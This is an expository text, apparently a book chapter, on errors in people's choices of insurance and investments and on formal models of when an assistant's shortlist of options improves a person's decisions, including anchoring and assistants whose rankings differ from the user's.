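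It is hard to tell whether people keep a plan out of inertia or because they like it. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, separated the two using a change in the plans at another large firm. He explains the comparison in *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), an article for the London School of Economics. Employees who joined the firm in the year that premiums changed had to choose a plan, while those who had joined a year earlier would keep their old one if they did nothing. Each group had about 1,500 people, and their demographics were almost identical, so they should have had similar tastes. Yet the newest employees were much less likely than the earlier group to choose comprehensive insurance, which had become more expensive.

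Handel estimates that inertia in choosing health plans made employees forgo an average of $2,032 a year, though the figure depends on his model of how much risk each employee faced and how much they disliked it.

The default is the option people get if they do nothing, and it can matter even when they have no previous choice to stick to. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 on a company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Of the employees hired in the year before the change, 49% were saving in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired after it. Most of the second group also kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked.

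Defaults do not always have such a strong effect. When the company in Bhargava and colleagues' study introduced its 48 plans, the default was the lowest-premium plan, which was not dominated. After an intensive campaign to get employees to choose for themselves, the default raised enrolment in that plan by only about 2 percentage points.

Helping enough people overcome inertia can have side effects. Suppose a comprehensive health plan covers five healthy people who cost $2,000 each and five ill people who cost $8,000 each. The average cost is $5,000. If an assistant persuades four of the healthy people to move to a cheaper plan, the average for those who stay rises to $7,000, and so does the premium if it has to cover the cost. Handel found that reducing inertia at the firm he studied would improve individual choices but lower welfare overall, because healthy and ill people would sort more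 sharply into different plans.

The result depends on the market. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* examines California's public insurance exchange, where four firms dominate and payments partly compensate insurers for taking on sicker customers. Insurers there can charge more because their customers rarely leave. Eliminating inertia would still increase the sorting, but it would also force insurers to compete, cutting average premiums by 13.2% and raising welfare by $902 per person a year.

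### When a dollar of premium counts for more than a dollar

In most insurance choices, no plan dominates another, which makes mistakes harder to identify. Abaluck and Gruber (2011) studied one such choice in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*. In 2006 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people over 65, began to offer drug coverage through private insurers. The typical buyer could choose from more than 40 stand-alone plans.

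Abaluck and Gruber used pharmacy records to estimate what each of 477,393 people would have paid in premiums and drug charges under every plan available to them. Only 12.2% had chosen the cheapest plan, though that is better than guessing among 40 plans. The average person could have saved 30.9% of their total spending.

This comparison uses the drugs people bought in 2006, which they could not have known in advance. But the gap was even larger when Abaluck and Gruber used the previous year's purchases instead. A dislike of uncertain costs does not explain most of the gap either. Over 70% of people could have found a cheaper plan that did not make their costs more variable, and the typical saving from such a switch was 23.3%.

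To find out what people were getting wrong, Abaluck and Gruber fitted a logit rule in which the utility of a plan is

β₀ × premium + β₁ × expected charges + β₂ × variance of charges + other features + error.

A dollar is worth the same whether it is spent on a premium or at the pharmacy counter, so the weights on premiums and expected charges, β₀ and β₁, should be equal. Features such as the deductible should have no weight of their own, because the model already includes their effect on the person's costs. But people gave premiums much more weight than expected charges. They also paid more for features than those features would save them, and gave almost no weight to protection against variable costs. The last finding depended most on how the researchers set up the model.

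One of these features was coverage of the "donut hole", a range of drug spending in which the standard plan paid nothing. Only people who spend a lot on drugs reach it. Yet at almost every level of spending, about 10% of people bought this coverage, including many who were unlikely to use it. Some of this pattern may come from the way the data were put together. The records showed each person's insurer but not always the exact plan, and where several plans fitted, Abaluck and Gruber assigned one at random in proportion to national enrolment. This would make the choice of coverage look less closely related to spending than it was.

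The bias towards low premiums was widespread. *Heterogeneity in Choice Inconsistencies Among the Elderly* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2011) found that people gave too little weight to drug charges regardless of age, sex or expected spending. *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2016) found that the savings people missed grew over time, mainly because the plans on offer changed. Neither individuals nor successive groups of buyers showed much sign of learning.

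### Mistakes or hidden preferences?

Abaluck and Gruber could estimate what a plan would cost each person but could not observe everything the person liked about it. Someone who pays $100 more for an insurer whose helpline she trusts looks the same in the cost data as someone who wasted $100. Their model included a rating of service quality and allowed some brands to be more popular than others, but people may differ in which brand they trust.

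Jonathan Ketcham, Nicolai Kuminoff and Christopher Powers raised this objection in a comment of the same name, *Choice inconsistencies among the elderly* (2016). They found that 79% of decisions between 2006 and 2010 satisfied the basic axioms of consumer theory, assuming the buyer had full information. They also found that their model predicted new choices better when they ruled out psychological biases.

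In a published reply, Abaluck and Gruber argued that such a test misses many mistakes because it accepts any choice that some preference could justify. Suppose someone pays $400 more for a plan that makes her costs very slightly more predictable. An extremely cautious person might do the same, so her choice passes the test, even if she has never shown such caution elsewhere and misread the brochure. They also reported that their original model held up under the checks their critics proposed and fitted the data better overall than a model without mistakes.

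The 79% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of good choices than an estimate of it. But the 30.9% saving doesn't measure harm either, since some people presumably got something they valued for the extra money. More data on choices and prices would be unlikely to settle the disagreement, because the two sides differ on how readily to assume that a buyer had a good reason for a choice.

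This problem mostly doesn't arise with dominated options, because no attitude to risk or state of health could justify choosing one. At the company that Bhargava and colleagues studied, all the plans came from one insurer, so a better helpline could not have been the reason anyone paid the extra $638.

In an experiment published in 2010 as *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian asked participants, including MBA students, to divide $10,000 between four funds that all tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They rewarded participants according to how their portfolios later performed. Since the funds held essentially the same shares, the best strategy was to put everything in the one with the lowest fees. In real life an investor might accept higher fees for better customer service, but participants would get no service from these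 funds.

People choosing between index funds overwhelmingly failed to minimise fees. Listing the fees on a separate sheet helped, but most people still did not put all their money in the cheapest fund. They paid attention to each fund's average annual return since it began. Funds that track the same index can have very different averages if one started just before a boom and another just before a crash, but the difference does not predict which will do better next year. Those who chose the expensive funds seemed to sense that they were making a mistake, much as participants in Enke and Graeber's experiments doubted their less accurate answers.

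Small differences in fees add up. If an index returns 6% a year, $10,000 in a fund that charges 0.2% grows to about $30,900 in 20 years. In a fund that charges 1.2%, it grows to about $25,500.

### When a dominated plan may be a reasonable choice

Sometimes a comparison of options leaves out something that matters to the person choosing. In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2020) examined American employers that offered both a high-deductible and a lower-deductible plan. At a third of these firms, the high-deductible plan cost employees less however high their medical bills were, often by more than $1,000 a year. But the survey they used did not record which doctors each plan covered, so they assumed that the high-deductible plan's network was at least as good. For an employee whose own doctor accepts only the other plan, the high-deductible plan is not better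 in every respect.

Timing can also matter, because the "dominated" plan can be the better one for someone who is short of cash and expects an early bill. Suppose an employee choosing between the two plans in the first example has a $1,000 medical bill in January. The lower deductible saves her $450 that month and costs her about $43 a month in extra premiums after tax. With the higher deductible, she would have to find the $450 at once. If she had to borrow it and repaid the loan with the premiums she saved, she would end up worse off than with the lower deductible at an interest rate above roughly 26% a year, which is about what some credit cards charge.

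Leive, Friedberg and Davis (2024), in *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance*, tried to measure how often this happens at a large public university where a high-deductible plan was financially better for almost every employee. Most employees chose another plan and paid an average of $1,700 more a year. The researchers calculated that the cost of borrowing to pay early bills could explain 5% to 10% of these choices.

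Some of the others may reflect a real preference. In a survey, many employees kept choosing a dominated plan after seeing a bar graph of what each plan would cost. Some said they would rather pay higher premiums than have to think about money every time they needed care. That choice is hard to call a mistake by the standard of reflective judgment, even though it costs more.

Bhargava and colleagues considered this explanation for their own results and doubted that it applied to many people. The typical employee in a dominated plan paid $631 more in premiums to save an average of $259 in medical charges. That would make sense only if the employee minded paying a dollar for care 2.4 times as much as losing a dollar of pay. In the published version, they conclude that informed preferences of this kind were not the main cause.

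Leive and colleagues also found a pattern that a simple dislike of medical bills would not explain. The university added 50 cents to every dollar that employees put into a voluntary retirement account, up to a limit. Employees in dominated health plans were 29% more likely than others to forgo this money. Those who made both choices gave up an average of more than $7,000 in retirement savings over four years.

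A shortage of cash could explain both, and people who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency were more than twice as likely to do both. But this relationship halved once the researchers accounted for how well people understood their benefits and basic finance. Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for poorer employees' choices, because when the researchers offered money for correct answers to extra questions about benefits, people on lower incomes were more likely to try them but less likely to get them right.

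An assistant can often tell these cases apart by asking. If it explains that the plan with the lower deductible costs at least $138 more in every case, someone who had misunderstood the plans has a reason to switch. Someone who can't pay a large bill in January, or whose doctor is not covered, can say so.

### Inferior options that change the choice between the others

A dominated option can affect people's choices even if no one chooses it. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this as the attraction effect, or decoy effect. They started with two options that each had an advantage, such as a better product and a cheaper one, then added a third that was clearly worse than one of them but not clearly worse than the other. The option that dominated the third became more popular.

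Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky gave an example with real goods in 1992. They offered 106 people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people could choose the $6, the same pen or a less attractive pen. Only 2% took the less attractive pen, but the share who took the elegant one rose to 46%.

In any random utility model, adding a second pen can't raise the first pen's share above 36%, because it doesn't change anyone's estimates of the first pen or of the money. A person who would have taken the money either still takes it or switches to the second pen, so nobody switches to the first. This holds even if people differ in their tastes.

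The usual explanation is that people find it hard to compare a pen with money but easy to compare two pens, so the worse pen gives them a reason to choose the better one. The decoy effect is a systematic error, or at least a predictable influence, because anyone who knows which option the decoy resembles can predict which way choices will shift.

The pen experiment is weak evidence by itself. If the second pen had no effect, groups of that size would still differ by 10 percentage points or more about one time in eight. Many other experiments have found decoy effects, but in 2014 two teams reported that the effect was much harder to produce than earlier studies suggested. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn made 91 attempts and got a reliable effect in only 11. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it mostly when the options were described in numbers, such as a price and a quality rating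 out of 100. It usually disappeared when people saw pictures of the products or could experience the products directly.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that one option dominates the decoy and don't already have a strong preference between the original two. A decoy that is too unpleasant can also put people off the option it resembles. These conditions are plausible, and they fit the finding that the effect works better with numbers than with pictures, since it is easier to see that a rating of 70 is worse than 80 than that one hotel room looks worse than another. But the conditions often won't hold in everyday choices, which makes the effect less important there.

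When the conditions hold, even an obviously inferior option that almost nobody picks can make the one next to it look better than it is. An assistant that removes the inferior option could therefore change how people choose among the rest. In the pen experiment, removing the second pen might lead some people to take the money instead, but we can't tell from their choices whether they would be better off with the money.

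## When does a shortlist help a person who errs?

A shortlist helps Alice only if the assistant leaves off the options it should, and an app that should drop the town road may drop the motorway instead. In a model by Donahue and colleagues, n options have a true order from best to worst. The assistant ranks them all, with some errors, and shows its top k. The person has a noisy ranking of her own and takes whichever of the k options she ranks highest. The pair succeeds only if she picks the best of the n options.

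If the shortlist has only one option (k = 1), the assistant makes the choice, and if it has all n options, the person does. For sizes in between, Donahue and colleagues ask whether the person and the assistant do better together than either would alone (complementarity). In the basic version of their model, the person and the assistant each rank the options with some error around the same true order, their errors are independent, and the person can choose only from the shortlist.

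### Three routes and two noisy rankings

Suppose the app shows Alice two of her three routes. Alice and the app both rank the routes according to the Mallows model with an accuracy parameter of 1, so each would put the motorway first 66.5% of the time.

The app ranks the town road last 66.5% of the time, and then it shows the motorway and the ring road. Alice ranks the motorway above the ring road 73.1% of the time. The app ranks the ring road last 24.5% of the time, and then it shows the motorway and the town road, which Alice puts in the right order 84.4% of the time. On the remaining 9.0% of trips the app leaves out the motorway, and she can't take it. The probability that she ends up on the motorway is therefore

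0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844 = 0.486 + 0.207 = 0.693.

Together they find the best route 69.3% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than either would alone.

Alice and the app together do better than an app that simply chooses its own favourite when the app ranks the motorway second and Alice picks it anyway. They do worse when the app ranks the motorway first and she picks the other route.

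| Routes shown | Alice rescues the app | Alice spoils its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway and ring road | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Motorway and town road | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Total | 18.6% | 15.9% |

When the app shows the two best routes, rescues and spoils cancel out exactly. The whole gain comes from trips on which it shows the town road. On those trips, the motorway and the town road are the app's top two. Reversing them would put only one more pair in the wrong order, and the app has them the right way round 73.1% of the time. In Alice's ranking the ring road often lies between them, so she would have to make more mistakes to reverse them. She is therefore more likely than the app to put them in the right order.

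In this example, no other way of combining the two rankings would do better. Even someone who saw both rankings in full, but knew nothing else about the routes, would find the motorway at most 69.3% of the time. The gain is somewhat larger when there are more options to begin with. With ten options and the same accuracy, the person and the assistant each find the best option 63.2% of the time alone. Together they find it 67.9% of the time if the assistant shows two options.

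### Why two options always help equal partners

Donahue and colleagues proved that a shortlist of two always achieves complementarity when there are three or more options in total and the person and assistant are equally accurate, make independent errors and follow the Mallows model.

The proof pairs every rescue with a spoil. Swapping the motorway with the app's first choice, in both the app's ranking and Alice's, turns any case in which she rescues the app into one in which she spoils its choice. Swapping the same two routes again restores the original case, so each rescue has exactly one partner and no spoil is left over. Here is one such pair.

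| | App's ranking | Alice's ranking | She picks | Wrong pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Town, motorway, ring | Motorway, ring, town | Motorway | 2 |
| Spoil | Motorway, town, ring | Town, ring, motorway | Town | 4 |

At an accuracy of 1, each additional wrong pair makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely. This rescue has two fewer wrong pairs than its partner, so it is about 7.4 times as likely.

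The remaining step is to show that a rescue is at least as likely as the spoil it is matched with. In a rescue from a shortlist of two, the assistant must rank the best option second. The swap moves that option up one place, which corrects exactly one pair and makes the assistant's ranking more likely. In the person's ranking, the swap moves the best option down m places, which creates m wrong pairs. It also moves the other option up past at most m − 1 others, which corrects at most m − 1 pairs. Her ranking therefore gains at least one wrong pair overall. Because she and the assistant are equally accurate, this at least cancels the assistant's correction, so the spoil is no more likely than the rescue.

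Rescues are therefore at least as likely as spoils in every pair, and more likely in some. Three routes make six pairs. Rescues and spoils are equally likely in five of them, and the pair in the table accounts for the entire 2.8 points.

This argument works only for a shortlist of two. On a longer shortlist, the assistant may rank the best option third or lower, and the swap can then correct several of the assistant's pairs at once. Song and colleagues later used a different method to prove that equally accurate partners gain from a shortlist of any size between one option and all of them. Their result also covers people who value several options, as long as the assistant's underlying ranking of those options matches the person's.

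### When one of them is more accurate

Equal accuracy is a special case, and the results change quickly as the gap between the partners' accuracies grows. In the next table, Alice's accuracy stays at 1, so on her own she finds the motorway 66.5% of the time. The app shows her two routes.

| App's accuracy | App alone | Together | Finds the motorway most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 63.0% | Alice, choosing from all three |
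| 0.8 | 60.6% | 67.2% | Alice, choosing from the app's two |
| 1 | 66.5% | 69.3% | Alice, choosing from the app's two |
| 1.5 | 78.6% | 72.2% | The app |
| Perfect | 100% | 73.1% | The app |

An app with an accuracy of 0.8 is worse than Alice at finding the best route, but its shortlist still improves her choices. At an accuracy of 1.5, the shortlist raises her success rate from 66.5% to 72.2%, but the app would reach 78.6% if it chose for her. With the shortlist, she picks the best route on 13.2% of trips when the app ranked another first, and passes over the best route on 19.5% when the app ranked it first. Combining their rankings in another way wouldn't beat the app alone, because at this gap in accuracy it is always best to take the app's first choice, whatever Alice thinks. A perfect app's shortlist would help her hardly any more, since it would always contain the motorway and the ring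 road, the pair she finds hardest to tell apart.

When Alice's accuracy parameter is 1, the pair does better than either partner alone only if the app by itself would be right between 58.7% and 70.4% of the time. This range extends further below her own rate of 66.5% than above it, and Donahue and colleagues show the same asymmetry at other levels of accuracy. With three options and a shortlist of two, a person always gains from an assistant whose accuracy parameter is slightly below hers, as long as hers is at most 1.3 times the assistant's and at most 0.3 above it. But once the accuracies are above about 1, an assistant whose accuracy is 0.15 higher than the person's would do better choosing alone.

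The result also depends on who makes the final choice. If Alice has an accuracy of 1.5 and the app has 1, they find the motorway 77.1% of the time, compared with 72.2% if their accuracies are swapped. An app with an accuracy of 1 already includes the motorway in its top two on 91% of trips, and raising its accuracy to 1.5 increases this only to 96%. They find the motorway only if Alice also gets the final comparison right, so her accuracy affects the result more directly. Even so, 77.1% is less than the 78.6% she would achieve without the app. Donahue and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations with ten options and normally distributed errors.

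Counting rescues and spoils also works outside the shortlist model. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider yes-or-no decisions in which a person sees an AI system's answer before giving a final one. If she never departs from an answer they both gave, her final decisions are more accurate than either her own initial answers or the system's if and only if she is right more often than wrong both when she overrules the system and when she switches to its answer. In three of the seven clinical studies they analysed, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone, and in all three the clinicians alone had been slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who on balance made its answers worse when they overruled it.

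### Showing options or choosing outright

Under the model, an assistant whose only goal is to maximise the chance that the best option is chosen should choose for the person if it is clearly more accurate than they are, show a shortlist if the two are about equally accurate, and show every option if it is clearly less accurate. Donahue and colleagues point out that algorithms already outperform people in many of the settings where people use them, which makes it hard for a person and an algorithm together to do better there than either would alone.

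Accuracy here means how well the assistant can estimate the person's own ranking of the options. A navigation app may predict journey times far better than Alice can and still misjudge which route is best for her, if it has no information about how she feels about tolls and scenery. An assistant that compares its record on journey times with hers could conclude that it should choose the route for her, when it shouldn't even draw up the shortlist.

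Song and colleagues doubt that "the assistant alone" is a good standard for choices that depend on taste, because the assistant's performance depends on how well it happens to match the person. They therefore compare the pair only with the person alone. The shortlist from the app with an accuracy of 1.5 meets that standard, since Alice does better with it than without it, but it fails the standard of complementarity. Whether complementarity matters depends on whether the app could really make the choice for her. A doctor's software or a navigation app could make the choice itself, at least technically, but few people would let a program choose their job.

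Comparing a shortlist with the person choosing alone can also be unrealistic. Donahue and colleagues describe a hiring manager with 500 applications and time for ten interviews. She cannot assess all 500 as carefully as she would assess ten, so her accuracy without a shortlist would be lower than it is in the model. A shortlist from a mediocre assistant may therefore be much better for her than no shortlist.

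Complementarity has also been criticised, in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), as an after-the-fact measure of accuracy that ignores the size of the gain and what it takes to achieve it. In the three-route example, the gain is one extra trip by the motorway in every 36. Alice might reasonably do without the app if it took her an extra minute to use each time, but if it saved her a minute, she might want it even with no gain in accuracy.

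### When the person follows the assistant's order

So far Alice has treated the two routes on her screen as an unordered pair. In practice an app usually puts its favourite at the top, and people tend to think better of whatever is at the top of a list. Anchoring is the pull of the assistant's ordering on the person's own judgment. Donahue and colleagues give the pull a weight w between 0 and 1. The person's ranking is then less likely the further it is from a mixture of the true order and the order the assistant gave:

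distance = (1 − w) × (pairs that differ from the true order) + w × (pairs that differ from the assistant's order).

With a weight of 0, her errors are independent of the assistant's. With a weight of 1, she treats the assistant's ranking as correct and can err only in following it. The table shows the results for three routes, two of them on the shortlist, when both partners have an accuracy of 1.

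| Weight on the app's order | Together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 0.75 | 58.6% |
| 1 | 55.2% |

Either partner alone would choose the motorway 66.5% of the time, so the pair has no advantage once the weight passes about 0.22. At a weight of 1, Alice picks the app's second choice on 26.9% of trips, whether or not it is the motorway. The app ranks the motorway first much more often than second, so she turns down a motorway it ranked first on 17.9% of trips and picks one it ranked second on only 6.6%.

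Donahue and colleagues prove that a fully anchored person always makes the pair worse than the assistant alone, for any shortlist of two or more options and however accurate the person or the assistant is. The proof uses the same swap as before. Swapping the best option with the assistant's first choice in both rankings doesn't change how close the person's ranking is to the assistant's, so hers is just as likely as before. The assistant's own ranking becomes more likely because the best option is now first, so every spoil is more likely than the rescue it is matched with.

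In this version of full anchoring, Alice believes that the app's order is correct, yet she often fails to take the first route on the list. If she always took it, the pair would do exactly as well as the app. They do worse because she makes errors while trying to follow the app and adds no information of her own. Real people who trust an assistant completely may just accept its first suggestion, and for them the model is too pessimistic.

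Partial anchoring is more realistic, and Donahue and colleagues simulated it with five options and equally accurate partners. The pair could still beat the assistant alone when the anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short. With stronger anchoring, the best shortlist could shrink to a single option, in effect leaving the choice to the assistant. Donahue and colleagues found a similar pattern in a random utility model, in which the assistant's order shifts the person's estimates. For example, if the app puts the town road first, Alice's estimate of its utility is centred somewhere between its true value of 0 and the motorway's value of 2.

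If people anchor, the obvious remedy is to show the shortlist without the ranking. An app could put its two routes in random order and leave off labels such as "recommended". Alice might still lean towards the first route, as Duffy and Smith's participants leaned slightly towards the line on the left, but her lean would no longer follow the app's mistakes. The app could also ask for her own favourite before showing her anything.

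Withholding the app's ranking discards information. In the three-route example, this doesn't reduce Alice's chance of success when she and the app are equally accurate, because 69.3% is the most that anyone could achieve using the two rankings. When the app's accuracy is 1.5, withholding the ranking reduces her chance a lot. It would help her most to know which route the app put first, since she would succeed 78.6% of the time by taking it. The case for hiding the order is therefore good when the partners are about equally accurate, but poor when the assistant is far more accurate.

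### Shared information

Even a person who never sees the assistant's order may make the same mistakes as the assistant. For example, Alice and her app might both rely on the same faulty traffic report. Donahue and colleagues treat this as another reason the two rankings might be correlated, but its effect can be milder than that of anchoring. Suppose the shared report leads Alice and the app to the same ranking on half of all trips, and their errors are independent on the other half. When the rankings are the same, she picks the app's first choice and the pair does as well as either alone. Overall they find the motorway 67.9% of the time, so in this case shared errors halve the gain but don't cause a loss.

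A person can mistake an assistant's agreement for confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who estimates a quantity, such as a journey time, instead of choosing from a shortlist. She has some evidence of her own and also sees an AI system's estimate, which is based partly on evidence she already has. She averages the two estimates as if they were independent, and so counts the shared evidence twice.

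If less than half of the system's evidence overlaps with Alice's, its estimate always improves on what she would do alone. If more than half overlaps, a weak system makes her do worse, because counting the shared evidence twice does more harm than the little new information does good. Amin and colleagues derive exact limits. If Alice's general knowledge of the roads is as informative as what she has observed this morning, and she already has two-thirds of the app's evidence, the pair beats both partners only when the app is between 67% and 111% as informative as her observations. Below that range Alice does better alone, and above it the app does. If more than three-quarters of the evidence overlaps, the pair never beats both.

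These limits depend on the mistake the person makes. Someone who knew how much her evidence overlapped with the app's could discount its estimate to match, and she would never be worse off for having seen it. But this is hard for people who don't know what information an app uses. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap. Complementarity seems to be rare in practice. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that experiments typically fail to find it.

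### How the person compares what is left

In the Mallows model, the gain depends on Alice having ranked all three routes in her head before she chooses. If she ranked only the two on the screen, she would be right 73.1% of the time about either pair. The app includes the motorway on 91.0% of trips, so she would choose correctly on 73.1% of that 91.0%, or 66.5% of all trips. There would be no gain, because she and the app would each achieve exactly that rate alone.

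The line experiments weaken this objection because they showed that people don't find all pairs equally hard, and the logit rule fits their results better. If Alice and the app both follow that rule, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and a noise scale of 1, each finds the motorway 66.5% of the time alone, and together they find it 72.9% of the time. The gain is more than twice as large as in the Mallows model, and it no longer matters whether Alice thinks about the missing route. The result therefore seems to hold as long as the assistant's mistakes tend to put clearly worse options on the shortlist, where the person can recognise them.

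### When second best is nearly as good

Donahue and colleagues count only the best option as a success, which suits a medical diagnosis better than a drive to work. If Alice's routes have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, she cares about her average loss. In the Mallows example with equal accuracy, the shortlist reduces that loss from 0.42 to 0.37 per trip. She takes the ring road on 24.5% of trips with or without the shortlist, but with it she takes the town road on 6.2% of trips instead of 9.0%. If the ring road were almost as good as the motorway, nearly all her loss would come from the town road, and the shortlist would cut her average loss by almost a third.

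The contrast with the more accurate app still holds under this change in the standard, though less clearly. At an accuracy of 1.5, the app alone would lose 0.25 per trip and the pair loses 0.32. But the two put Alice on the town road almost equally often, on 3.9% of trips for the app alone and 3.8% for the pair. If she hardly cared whether she took the motorway or the ring road, she would lose very little by making the final choice herself.

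### Looking beyond the shortlist

Donahue and colleagues assume that the person cannot go outside the shortlist, reasoning that people often have no time to consider every option. The gain from the shortlist requires this assumption, but most real apps let the user scroll down or ask for more.

In the example with equal accuracy, Alice's favourite of the three routes is missing from the shortlist on 18.0% of trips. On 6.0% of trips, the missing favourite is the motorway, so she can't take the best route. On 8.8%, she wrongly prefers another route, but takes the motorway because that route is missing. On the remaining 3.2%, she chooses wrongly with or without the shortlist. With the shortlist, she therefore takes the best route more often, by 2.8 percentage points, which is the difference between 8.8 and 6.0.

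Now suppose the app has a button that shows all the routes, and Alice presses it whenever her favourite is missing. She always ends up with her favourite, so she is right 66.5% of the time, the same as without a shortlist. If the app is bad, with an accuracy of 0.5, the button raises how often she is right from 63.0% to 66.5%.

The button would preserve some of the gain only if Alice used it mostly when her favourite was the best route. That might happen if she pressed it only when she felt sure. Enke and Graeber's participants gave more consistent answers when they expressed less doubt, so people's confidence is some guide to their errors. But if Alice overestimates the motorway traffic every morning, she may feel quite sure that she wants the ring road even when the motorway is better.

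## What if the assistant ranks the options differently from the person?

So far, Alice and her app have made errors around the same true ranking of the routes. A misaligned assistant has an underlying ranking that differs from the person's, apart from any noise. Such an assistant can still be better than an aligned one.

In Song and colleagues' original example, Alice sometimes mistakes the ring road for the best route. An app that ranked the routes as she does would show her the motorway and the ring road, and she would still choose wrongly one time in ten. She would always choose correctly with a misaligned app that ranks the town road above the ring road. That ranking is a mistake by Alice's standards, but it makes the app leave out the one route she confuses with the motorway.

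### Swapping two options

Suppose an assistant's underlying ranking orders two options the same way the person does, and a second assistant is identical except that it reverses those two. Song and colleagues prove that with the second assistant, the person is less likely to end up with the better of the two and more likely to end up with each of the other options. The swap helps her if both swapped options are worthless to her, because everything she values becomes more likely, but it hurts her if one of them is her favourite.

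The two assistants differ only in how often they show shortlists with exactly one of the swapped options. If an app swaps the ring road and the town road, the motorway appears beside the town road more often and beside the ring road less often. Alice finds the town road easier to reject, so she takes the motorway more often. The proof covers any model in which a ranking becomes less likely when a pair moves into the wrong order, including the Mallows and Plackett–Luce models.

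If a person gets value only from her favourite option, repeated swaps lead to the best assistant for her. This assistant ranks her favourite first and the other options in the reverse of her order, so her worst option comes second and her second-best comes last. The worst assistant for her ranks her favourite last and keeps the other options in her order.

The table shows all six rankings an app could have for three routes. Alice and the app both follow the Mallows model with an accuracy of 1, and the app shows two routes. Alice picks the motorway 66.5% of the time without the app.

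| App's underlying ranking | Alice takes the motorway |
|---|---|
| Motorway, town, ring | 74.0% |
| Motorway, ring, town (same as Alice's) | 69.3% |
| Town, motorway, ring | 62.7% |
| Ring, motorway, town | 56.2% |
| Town, ring, motorway | 27.2% |
| Ring, town, motorway | 25.5% |

The apps in the first two rows include the motorway equally often. But the misaligned one shows it beside the town road on 66.5% of trips and beside the ring road on 24.5%, the reverse of the app with Alice's ranking. She is right more often when the other route is the town road (84.4% against 73.1%), so with the misaligned app she succeeds on

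0.665 × 0.844 + 0.245 × 0.731 = 0.740

of her trips. That is more than the 69.3% that was the limit for any way of combining two equally accurate rankings with the same underlying order.

Song and colleagues conclude that designers should perhaps not always personalise an assistant to each user, and that users might sometimes look for less personalised tools, for example by deleting cookies. The table gives reason for caution, because only two of the six rankings give Alice a better result than choosing alone. With an app whose ranking was picked at random, she would take the motorway just 52.5% of the time on average. A misaligned ranking helps her only if it still puts her favourite at the top, and deleting cookies doesn't guarantee that.

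### What the designer has to know

An app with Alice's own underlying ranking would not get the same benefit by showing its first and third choices instead of its first and second. Alice would then find the motorway only 61.0% of the time, which is worse than having no app. When such an app makes a mistake about the motorway, it usually ranks it second, and so would leave it off the list. The misaligned app in the top row shows its top two, so it still lists the motorway after a small mistake.

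To build that app, a designer would need to know Alice's second-best route in order to put it last. A designer who knew that would often know her favourite too, and could show her only that route. A misaligned assistant therefore has an advantage only when it offers at least two options. With Alice's accuracy at 1, the app in the top row should offer a second route only if it picks the motorway first less than 79.5% of the time. For an app with her own ranking, the limit is 70.4%.

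A designer may have to show several options anyway, because the person wants a choice or because the assistant's information changes from day to day. An app might have a long record of Alice confusing the motorway with the ring road, but only uncertain information about this morning's traffic. In that case it makes sense to favour shortlists whose options are easy to tell apart.

### A companion that is easy to reject

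The 74.0% counts only trips by the motorway. If the ring road is also worth something to Alice, replacing it with the town road makes her remaining mistakes worse. With her usual utilities of 2, 1 and 0, she loses an average of 0.37 per trip with the app that shares her ranking and 0.39 with the misaligned one. Both losses are smaller than the 0.42 she loses alone.

For three options and a shortlist of two, the point at which the advantage reverses has a simple formula. Let the motorway be worth 1 and the town road 0, and let q = exp(−φ), where φ is Alice's accuracy. The misaligned app is better for her only if the ring road is worth less than

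(1 − q) / (1 + q + q²).

The app's accuracy doesn't affect this limit. It is 1 in the table below.

| Alice's accuracy | Motorway, with same-ranking app | Motorway, with misaligned app | Misaligned app is better if the ring road is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.2% | 48.9% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 61.6% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 69.3% | 74.0% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 82.3% | 86.1% | 0.75 |

A very noisy person can hardly tell the routes apart, so pairing a route with an inferior one hardly reduces her mistakes and makes each of them worse. The misaligned app is better for her only if the ring road is almost worthless. The suggestion that misalignment is most useful for people who don't know their own preferences well therefore holds only up to a point. These people make more mistakes that an assistant could prevent, but they are also less able to benefit from the contrast between the options.

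Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with four options. When the options were nearly equal in value, it hardly mattered which ranking the assistant had. As the differences grew, the assistant with the person's own ranking did best. The assistant with the reversed tail did better only when the favourite was worth far more than the other options.

The logit rule shows more directly which route is best to offer beside the motorway. If the other route is worse by δ and the noise scale is s, Alice's average loss is δ / (1 + exp(δ/s)). Here are some values for s = 1.

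| How much worse the companion is | Alice picks it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.27 |
| 1.28 | 21.8% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 |

The average loss peaks when the other option is worse than the favourite by about 1.28 times the noise scale. In Duffy and Smith's line experiment, the noise scale of 6.6 pixels implies a peak at a difference of about 8 pixels, and the average loss was highest at 7. An assistant can therefore pair the favourite with something almost as good, so that a mistake matters little, or with something clearly worse, so that mistakes are rare, and avoid options in between.

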